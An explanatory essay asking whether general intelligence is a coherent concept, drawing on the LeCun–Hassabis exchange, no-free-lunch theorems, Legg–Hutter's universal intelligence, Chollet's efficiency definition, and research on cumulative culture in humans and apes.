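In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

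Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Hassabis claimed that the human brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He did not claim that people are universal intelligences, which would do well at every problem a computer could solve, and he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. LeCun was talking about what people can do with the brains and lifetimes they actually have.

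### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, develop LeCun's view at length, with LeCun as a co-author. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities around the tasks that mattered for our ancestors' survival.
2. People cannot reach a high level at many tasks outside that range, however hard they train. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is no match for a good computer program.
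3. People seem general only because we take our own range of abilities as the standard and cannot perceive what it leaves out.
4. Every system has limited resources, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that spreads itself over many.
5. AI can be extremely useful without being general, just as people are.

They conclude that researchers should stop aiming for AGI and instead build systems that can quickly learn to excel at whatever matters.

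According to Step 3, people who call humans general are arguing in a circle, because they define generality as the range of things humans can do. That would be a fair complaint about such a definition, but people can recognise a clear example of something before they can define it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument along these lines, in which humans are a paradigm case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator is not, and we can know this without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.

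Goldfeder and colleagues support step 4 by imagining a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, so that each task's share approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share. But a child who learns long multiplication can multiply any two numbers, so one procedure lets her solve infinitely many problems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but they emphasise that tasks may also compete for a system's capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold, which specialises in predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would predict them as well, unless it developed specialised parts for each job. AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can become, but not how much worse a generalist built with the same resources would be.

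In a toy model from *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, whether a specialist or a generalist AI is more powerful depends on how much effort each takes to build. Each AI has social, spatial and scientific abilities scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. If (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, the specialist is more powerful, at 2,500 against 1,000. But if the same effort could produce a generalist at (15, 15, 15), its power would be 3,375. We don't know how much effort each would really take, so we can't use the model to decide between specialists and generalists.

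Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly the system learns new skills.

This is an odd replacement for generality, because a system that could learn to beat humans at anything humans do would be an extremely general learner. The proposal mostly drops the requirement that the system already be good at everything. The measure also needs more detail. If one system reaches the level of a decent club player at chess in an hour and never improves, and another takes a week to become unbeatable, speed alone does not settle which has more SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined. They say the exact definition is largely a separate matter, but that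 definition determines which tasks outside the human range the system must be able to learn.

### Chess and Turing machines

LeCun argues that human intelligence isn't general, and he uses chess as an example. "We suck" at it, he said on a podcast. Playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and the brain has too little memory to explore much of it. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he adds that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess.

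The gadget shows that people are not very good at chess compared with what is possible. But generality is about how many kinds of thing a mind can do or learn, and people can learn chess. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and less about skin than a dermatologist, but her knowledge is more general than either of theirs. The chess example refutes only the stronger claim that people can learn to do anything as well as it can be done.

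Hassabis replied that it was amazing for humans to have invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book about superintelligence. They point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but humans have gone faster and deeper in machines they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human intelligence isn't universal and think that generality comes in degrees. This seems right, although no single person invented the aeroplane or the submarine from scratch, so these examples are better evidence of what many people can do together than of what an individual mind can do.

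Hassabis also said that brains are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines can run any program, and so can a patient person with a pencil and endless paper. So in principle, a beginner could beat Carlsen by working through Deep Blue's program by hand. But Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions each second, and at a minute per position, the beginner would need about 380 years to do one second of its work.

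Even with unlimited time, being able to run a program is different from being able to learn one. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the program first. A person could try one program after another until something worked, but a laptop could do that too. Since every laptop is roughly a Turing machine, being one can't be enough for general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. The arithmetic supports this claim. Objects with 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether they are red or whether they float, have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of features. Nearly all possible rules for sorting these combinations into two groups have no description much shorter than a full list of which group each combination belongs to, and no brain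 could hold a list that long.

Some rules are too long for a person to hold in memory, but no computer could hold them either, so this is no reason to think that people are unusually narrow. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* pointed out that humans would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a random complicated Turing machine, and a commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it. The rules that are too long to hold are also just lists of unrelated answers, which hardly anyone would want to learn.

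### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. In the version David Wolpert proved in 1996, a learner sees the yes-or-no labels of some examples and guesses the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples, every learner gets exactly 50% of its guesses right.

A small case is easy to prove. There are three mushrooms, one small, one medium and one large, and each is either poisonous (P) or edible (E). The learner finds out about the small and medium ones and has to guess about the large one. One simple rule is to guess that the large mushroom is like the medium one:

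| Small | Medium | Large | Guess for large | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | P | P | right |
| P | P | E | P | wrong |
| P | E | P | E | wrong |
| P | E | E | E | right |
| E | P | P | P | right |
| E | P | E | P | wrong |
| E | E | P | E | wrong |
| E | E | E | E | right |

The rule is right in four cases out of eight, and no other rule can do better. The eight cases form four pairs, and the two cases in each pair differ only in the large mushroom. The learner can't tell which of the two it is in, so it has to make the same guess in both and is right in only one. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the learner guesses "poisonous" with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in one case and 1 − *p* in the other, which averages ½.

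The same argument works for any number of mushrooms. For every labelling in which an unseen mushroom is poisonous, there is another that is identical except that this mushroom is edible.

The theorem is correct, but it depends on counting all the labellings equally, which assumes that what the learner has seen is no guide to what it hasn't. If mushrooms that grow together tend to be alike, some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose the two labellings in which all three mushrooms match are each three times as likely as each of the other six. The weights then add up to 12, and the rule of copying the medium mushroom is right in labellings with a total weight of 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. That rule is now right 67% of the time, and the opposite rule 33%.

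When all labellings count equally, specialists do no better than generalists. A mushroom expert would also average 50%, so this version of the theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists. Another version better supports the argument made by Goldfeder and colleagues. For every learner, there is some task at which it will probably do badly but a different learner would do perfectly, so no learner is universal. Goldfeder and colleagues are also right that a learner can beat guessing only by making assumptions about the problems it will face. But one assumption might cover a very wide range of problems if they have something in common.

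*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real-world problems share a common feature, simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most possible data can't be compressed this way. Of all strings of ones and zeros with a given length, at most one in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The average in the no-free-lunch theorem is therefore almost entirely over patternless data.

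Real data has structure that random data lacks. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, and most of the labels took up far less space than random ones would have. They also arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks as if the numbers were pixels in an image, then trained computer vision networks on them. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, even though the data wasn't visual.

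The networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. The language model GPT-3 was much more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, and larger versions of the model had a stronger bias. Even untrained networks had some of this bias. A learner that can represent many patterns but is biased towards simple ones can therefore do well in many fields without a different design for each.

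This is a good answer to the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out broadly capable learners, but there are two reasons for some caution. People rarely collect and publish data without patterns, so published datasets may make the world look more regular than it is. And a vision network that learns something about airline delays may still be worse at predicting them than a method designed for the job.

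### Universal intelligence

If equal weights are the problem, one solution is to choose better ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
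- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

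Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. We would not call that the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, because the weights are unequal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

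The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. This program scores higher than Deep Blue because it can pick up simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they thought people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Their 2007 view of humans' universal intelligence was already close to LeCun's.

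A deeper problem is that the weights depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Suppose that only two environments exist. One is a game from Legg and Hutter in which the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The other is a maze. In an ordinary language, the game might take 2 bits to describe and the maze 4, so their weights would be 1/4 and 1/16. In a language with a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the game 4, which would swap their weights.

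| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the alternating game | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reward in the maze | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score in the ordinary language | 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 ≈ 0.24 | 0.6/4 + 0.9/16 ≈ 0.21 |
| Score in the maze language | 0.9/16 + 0.2/4 ≈ 0.11 | 0.6/16 + 0.9/4 ≈ 0.26 |

Agent A is more intelligent when measured in the ordinary language, and agent B is more intelligent when measured in the maze language, although neither agent has changed. If one agent had been better in both environments, it would have ranked higher whatever the weights.

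Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. For any two languages, the complexity of an environment can differ by at most a fixed amount, because a program can translate one language into the other. They expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that other choices can give very bad results.

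AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if its own assumptions match the weights in the formula. An environment could be defined to give no reward ever again if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If this one environment has 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With another choice of weights, an agent that does nothing comes close to the top score.

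Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, since for each agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does. Their choices of weights are very contrived, and they call the languages behind them unnatural. But nobody has found a neutral way to define which languages are natural. Requiring that a language be easy to translate into some standard one would still leave us to choose the standard.

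No finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure for this reason, but a system can score highly without doing so. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. Leike and Hutter also showed that a finite table can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score if it lists what AIXI would do for long enough. Such a table might be impractically large, so nobody could use this result to build a system.

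The score is also hard to measure because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Researchers have to use approximations, such as the one Legg and Veness (2011) proposed in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's score depends only on performance, so in principle a huge table of memorised answers could count as highly intelligent. They accept this because they care about how well a system performs, not how it works. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks.

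Suppose two people who have never played cards learn the same game. After twenty rounds, one plays well and the other still struggles. By Chollet's definition, the first has shown more intelligence. If the other catches up after a thousand rounds, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. Chollet adjusts for experience (here, rounds of practice), for priors (the knowledge a system starts with), and for how much new situations differ from those the system has practised. Without these adjustments, a developer could make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, even if the system could not cope with anything new.

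This definition matches much of what people mean when they call someone a quick learner. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. A physicist who learns slowly but eventually solves a problem no one else could solve seems intelligent too. There is also no obvious way to compare the priors and experience of very different systems, such as a child born with a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution and a language model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

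Chollet measures intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks and does not claim that anything is intelligent across all possible tasks. He thinks researchers should compare general AI with humans, with both starting from similar knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues say their own definition is closest to his, but they reject the comparison with humans. They also think it is a contradiction in terms to call human intelligence general "in a limited sense", as he does. In ordinary language, though, "general" rarely means "without any limit", as the term "general store" shows.

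### Generality up to a level of difficulty

In *I.G.*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) starts from the same worry about limited resources as Goldfeder and colleagues. If a mind must concentrate on some problems at the expense of others, a general mind with limited resources seems impossible. His solution was an early version of the measure he and his colleagues published in 2021, which treats capability and generality as separate.

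He first considers two agents that attempt five tasks. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75. The other scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the agent that fails one task completely seems less general. Similarly, a person's *g* score does not show whether they always fail at one particular kind of problem.

We could measure generality by how little an agent's scores vary, but an agent that does well at easy tasks and badly at hard ones would then look narrow. Hernández-Orallo therefore takes difficulty into account. Suppose that agent C solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, and agent D solves half of the problems at every difficulty up to 10. Both have a capability (the area under the curve of success rates) of 5, since 5 × 1 = 10 × 0.5. The spread of an agent's successes is

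√(2*m* − capability²),

where *m* is the area under the curve after multiplying each success rate by its difficulty. For C, *m* is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For D, *m* is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. Since generality is 1 divided by the spread, D's is 0.2 and C's is infinite. C isn't infinitely intelligent, or even more capable than D. It just has no gaps below its limit.

On this measure, an agent can become more capable without becoming less general. If C learned to solve everything up to difficulty 9, its capability would rise to 9 and its spread would still be 0. Dhar and colleagues add a practical reason to look beyond the average score. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the average would not help predict how each would do on a different mix of tasks.

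Hernández-Orallo also draws a different lesson from evolution than Goldfeder and colleagues do, namely that scarce resources can favour handling several easy tasks over excelling at one hard task. Suppose an animal is equally likely to face any of three situations, two easy to handle and one hard. If handling both easy ones takes the same resources as handling the hard one, the animal is better off being able to handle the two easy ones.

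LeCun's chess example is most convincing as a point about how to measure difficulty. Humans look very general if tasks are rated by how hard people find them, but much more uneven if tasks are rated by how much computation they take. Walking across a rocky beach is easy for people but very hard to program, while chess is hard for people but turned out to be much easier to program. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, as evidence that evolution has shaped our sense of what is easy.

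### Generality with limits

No mind can be good at every possible problem, and no known way of weighting problems gives a neutral score for all minds. LeCun is right about that, and Hassabis does not seem to disagree. But a system can still be general in more limited ways. It can solve nearly all problems of many kinds up to some level of difficulty, or learn new skills efficiently across a wide range of tasks if its built-in assumptions suit the patterns in those tasks. Anyone who calls a system general in either sense has to state the range of problems, the scale of difficulty and the resources available.

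A superintelligent machine would not need to be general across all possible problems. It would have to outdo people mostly in domains where they already work, with finite brains and short lives. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a machine, though it doesn't show that anyone can build one either. The machine might not need to be a single generalist, since it could contain a separate specialist for each domain. LeCun himself told Manyika that he had "no question" that machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

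## How much of human capability comes from culture?

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares take human feats such as walking on the moon as evidence that something about our brains sets us apart from chimpanzees. Our brains are only about three times as large as those of other great apes, yet we control the future of chimpanzees. If a fairly modest difference in brains had such an effect, a machine with a much better "brain" might leave us as far behind as we left the apes.

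The people who flew to the moon relied on mathematics, metallurgy and rocket engineering that others had worked out over centuries. This is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. If cumulative culture explains most of the gap in capability between humans and chimpanzees, we can infer less from that gap about what a single superhuman mind could do.

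### What a foraging society knows

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C.

The Central Inuit, who lived in the region, made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. There were no trees, so they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To catch a seal, a hunter opened one of its breathing holes in the ice, smelled it to check that the seal still used it, and felt the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole with snow and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over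 the opening moved, showing that the seal had arrived.

In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two British ships at King William Island. His crew had set out with a large library and food for three years. When the food ran short, they left on foot, and all of them died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

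The comparison isn't entirely fair to Franklin, who had more than a hundred men to feed while Amundsen had six, and whose tinned food may have given the crew lead poisoning. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and the three-pronged fishing spear. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately.

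People ended up with tools too good for anyone to design, according to Boyd and colleagues, because it is much easier to improve a decent bow than to invent one. A small random change to a bow's length or taper has about an even chance of helping, but a large one usually makes it worse. Someone who copies a good bow starts close to the best design and can pass on any further improvement.

Some improvements are accidental. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, made even worse rudders, and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment. There, the rudders kept the kayaks steady, and fifty years of small changes turned the rudders into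 the modern kayak keel.

Copying does not automatically make a population better off, though. Suppose knowing the right technique is worth 10 to a hunter and working it out takes effort equal to 3, so people who learn for themselves net 7. The first imitators get 10 because they skip that effort, and imitation spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them learn outdated techniques. Imitation keeps spreading until imitators are right only 70% of the time and also average 7. The population is then no better off than before anyone copied. According to Boyd and colleagues, culture raises the average only if it also helps people produce better knowledge. It can do this by letting them experiment when that is easy and copy when it isn't, or by preserving small improvements.

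### Population size and innovation

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe a community as a "collective brain". They argue that its rate of innovation depends on how many people it has, how well they are connected, how they pass on knowledge, and how differently they think. A bigger population has more ideas and is less likely to lose a rare skill when its few experts die.

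Henrich had modelled the loss of skills in 2004. In his model, everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but some copies are better than others, and β measures how much they vary. If the copies follow a particular distribution with a long upper tail, the best copy differs from the original, on average, by

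−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

The skill improves over generations if this value is positive and decays if it is negative. If α is 9 and β is 1, the value for 4,000 people is −0.13, so the skill slowly decays. For 40,000 people it is about +2.2, so the skill improves even though nobody has become cleverer.

Henrich used the model to explain why technology became simpler in Tasmania, where rising seas cut off about 4,000 people from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones there from earlier periods, but when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate fish. Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians' simpler technology may have been adequate for their environment. People who can hunt seals and gather shellfish may gain little from fishing. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more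 broadly that population size does not explain past changes in technology.

Comparisons across societies haven't settled the dispute. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Larger populations generally had more, from 13 kinds among 1,100 people on Malekula to 71 among 275,000 in Hawaii. But Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with 8,000. Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food running out predicted the complexity of people's tools, while population size did not. People may need better tools where food is unreliable, whatever the size of their population. The two influences are hard to separate with so few societies to compare.

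Better data exist for the modern period. Henrich and Muthukrishna report a study by Winkler and colleagues, who combined American patents with census records from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, especially if the residents had a wide variety of surnames, which the researchers used as a rough measure of differences in background. People with the same surname also produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. Part of this pattern could arise because inventive people move to lively places, so Winkler and colleagues also studied immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

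More connection isn't always better. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that people who are too closely connected can all adopt whichever option leads early, before anyone has had time to develop a better one. For example, over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. Then in 1908 Henry Ford brought out the Model T, which was cheaper and went further before refuelling, and electric cars largely disappeared for a century.

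### Toddlers, apes and other animals

If humans are simply cleverer than other apes, young children should outperform apes at every kind of task. If evolution mainly gave us special skills for learning from one another, children should be ahead on social tasks first. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some were about objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others were about other minds, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on a few tasks.

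| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children's advantage was almost entirely in social skills, and it was largest in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for taking part in culture, and that these let children acquire most of their other skills.

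The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers, so equal scores on the physical tasks do not mean that the two species have equal physical intelligence. Toddlers' brains also have years of growth ahead, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that growth from the effects of culture. The children did better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks that involved understanding causes without handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

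The tests may also miss some differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the same tasks had results largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also do about as well as great apes on physical and social tasks. Either these animals are much more alike than most people suppose, or the tasks aren't hard enough to separate them.

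Animals of the same species differ from one another in ways that look like a general factor. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. For example, mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly. Burkart and colleagues warned that a statistical factor needs further testing before anyone treats it as intelligence, for the same reasons as *g* in humans.

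They also favoured a cultural explanation of how general intelligence evolved, in which animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better learners overall. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports evidence for this from a comparison of two kinds of orangutan in zoos, where both live in similar conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. General intelligence and culture may therefore be compatible explanations, because evolution can produce a more general learner by selecting for social learning.

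### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Laboratory experiments can speed up cultural change by treating each participant as a generation. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and its speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on where the centre of mass was. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements of the weights, with their speeds, to the next student.

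Across fourteen chains of five students, the average wheel speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. The students also predicted which of two wheels would be faster, and their average score on this test hardly changed, going from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5. In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This did not make the wheels noticeably faster, and students who inherited a theory about one property of the wheel became worse at understanding the other. Derex and colleagues concluded that a technology can improve without people understanding it better.

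François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed because it offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was never correct. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they report building their own wheel and writing new tests without that option. This time, participants' understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, but their scores on the original kind of test did not. Better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues called the original kind of test flawed because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing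 them.

All three experiments found that copying and adjusting make a device better over generations. The later two give good reason to doubt the original result about understanding, but they don't show that people need a full theory before they can improve anything. The wheel also has only two relevant properties, so it is weak evidence about kayaks. Other experiments have used paper aeroplanes and baskets. According to a review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, techniques are more likely to accumulate when people can teach each other or use language, and when groups are larger or only partly connected.

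### Minds that can use culture

The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes more of human capability to causal reasoning. In his view, humans occupy a "cognitive niche". They build mental models of how things work, use them to invent traps, tools and poisons suited to where they live, and improve these inventions through feedback. Other people can then learn each discovery with little effort. Pinker's account and the cultural one differ mostly over whether people usually understand the techniques they depend on.

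People often follow useful customs without knowing why they work. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant women from eating fish likely to contain toxins. The women share the same taboos but give very different explanations for them. Children also copy obviously unnecessary steps in a demonstration, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip them. Skipping them is a more efficient way to open a puzzle box, but copying every step is safer when one matters for reasons nobody can see.

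Understanding becomes more important when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who copy a technique blindly may be stuck if the usual materials run out, because they don't know which parts matter. Copying also can't explain how people made the first baskets. In experiments, people could plan and make a basket without ever having seen it done, which *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes to their ability to predict causes and effects.

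A mind also has to be able to absorb culture. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to do many things but not to speak. The case of Franklin's men shows that a human brain isn't enough without the right upbringing, and Gua's case shows that the reverse is also true. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, and argue only that this doesn't explain our success by itself.

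*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Henrich's work, goes much further, claiming that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none" and that our main advantage is an inborn urge to imitate. But being able to learn algebra from a teacher is an intellectual ability, and a very general one. If chimpanzees merely lacked the urge to imitate, Gua should have learned much more with enough encouragement.

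### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

How much culture matters depends on which creatures we are comparing.

**Humans and other apes.** Biology and culture both contribute to the difference between humans and other apes, and it may be impossible to give each a percentage. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that they evolved together. As useful knowledge accumulated, natural selection favoured bigger brains and longer childhoods for learning it, and bigger brains could hold more knowledge. Dividing the credit for the moon landing between brains and culture would then be like dividing the credit for a rectangle's area between its width and its height.

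Culture explains most of the difference in capability between modern and ancient humans. In the last few centuries, literacy has gone from rare to normal in much of the world, far too quickly for genes to explain it. People in 1517 had much the same brains as we do, but Yudkowsky argues that none of them could have recognised a plan for an air conditioner as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. Culture also gives people new ways of thinking, such as counting systems and fractions, so it improves their own abilities as well as their tools.

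Within one society, people share most of their culture, so other differences between them matter more. One is *g*, which predicts children's exam results quite well. But Henrich and Muthukrishna think we overrate brilliant individuals. Several people independently invented calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. This is good evidence that no single genius was indispensable, but weaker evidence that genius doesn't matter, because Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who each invented calculus, were both geniuses.

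The argument from apes concerns the first comparison. It shows that changes to brains can have enormous consequences once culture has had time to build on them, but it doesn't show what one improved brain could do in a week.

### Would a lone superhuman mind achieve much?

Chollet used culture to argue against sudden superintelligence in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". In his view our abilities lie mostly in books, computers, institutions and other people, and a better brain would not help much without a better environment. He argued that if brains were the main limit, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, but they generally don't. He concluded that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that no single AI could then build something greater than itself.

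Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He objected that people with very high IQs tell us little about machines because all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to favour the combination strongly. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and even Einstein could not have had many that others lacked. A machine, by contrast, might have a hundred times as much hardware as a person or a completely different design.

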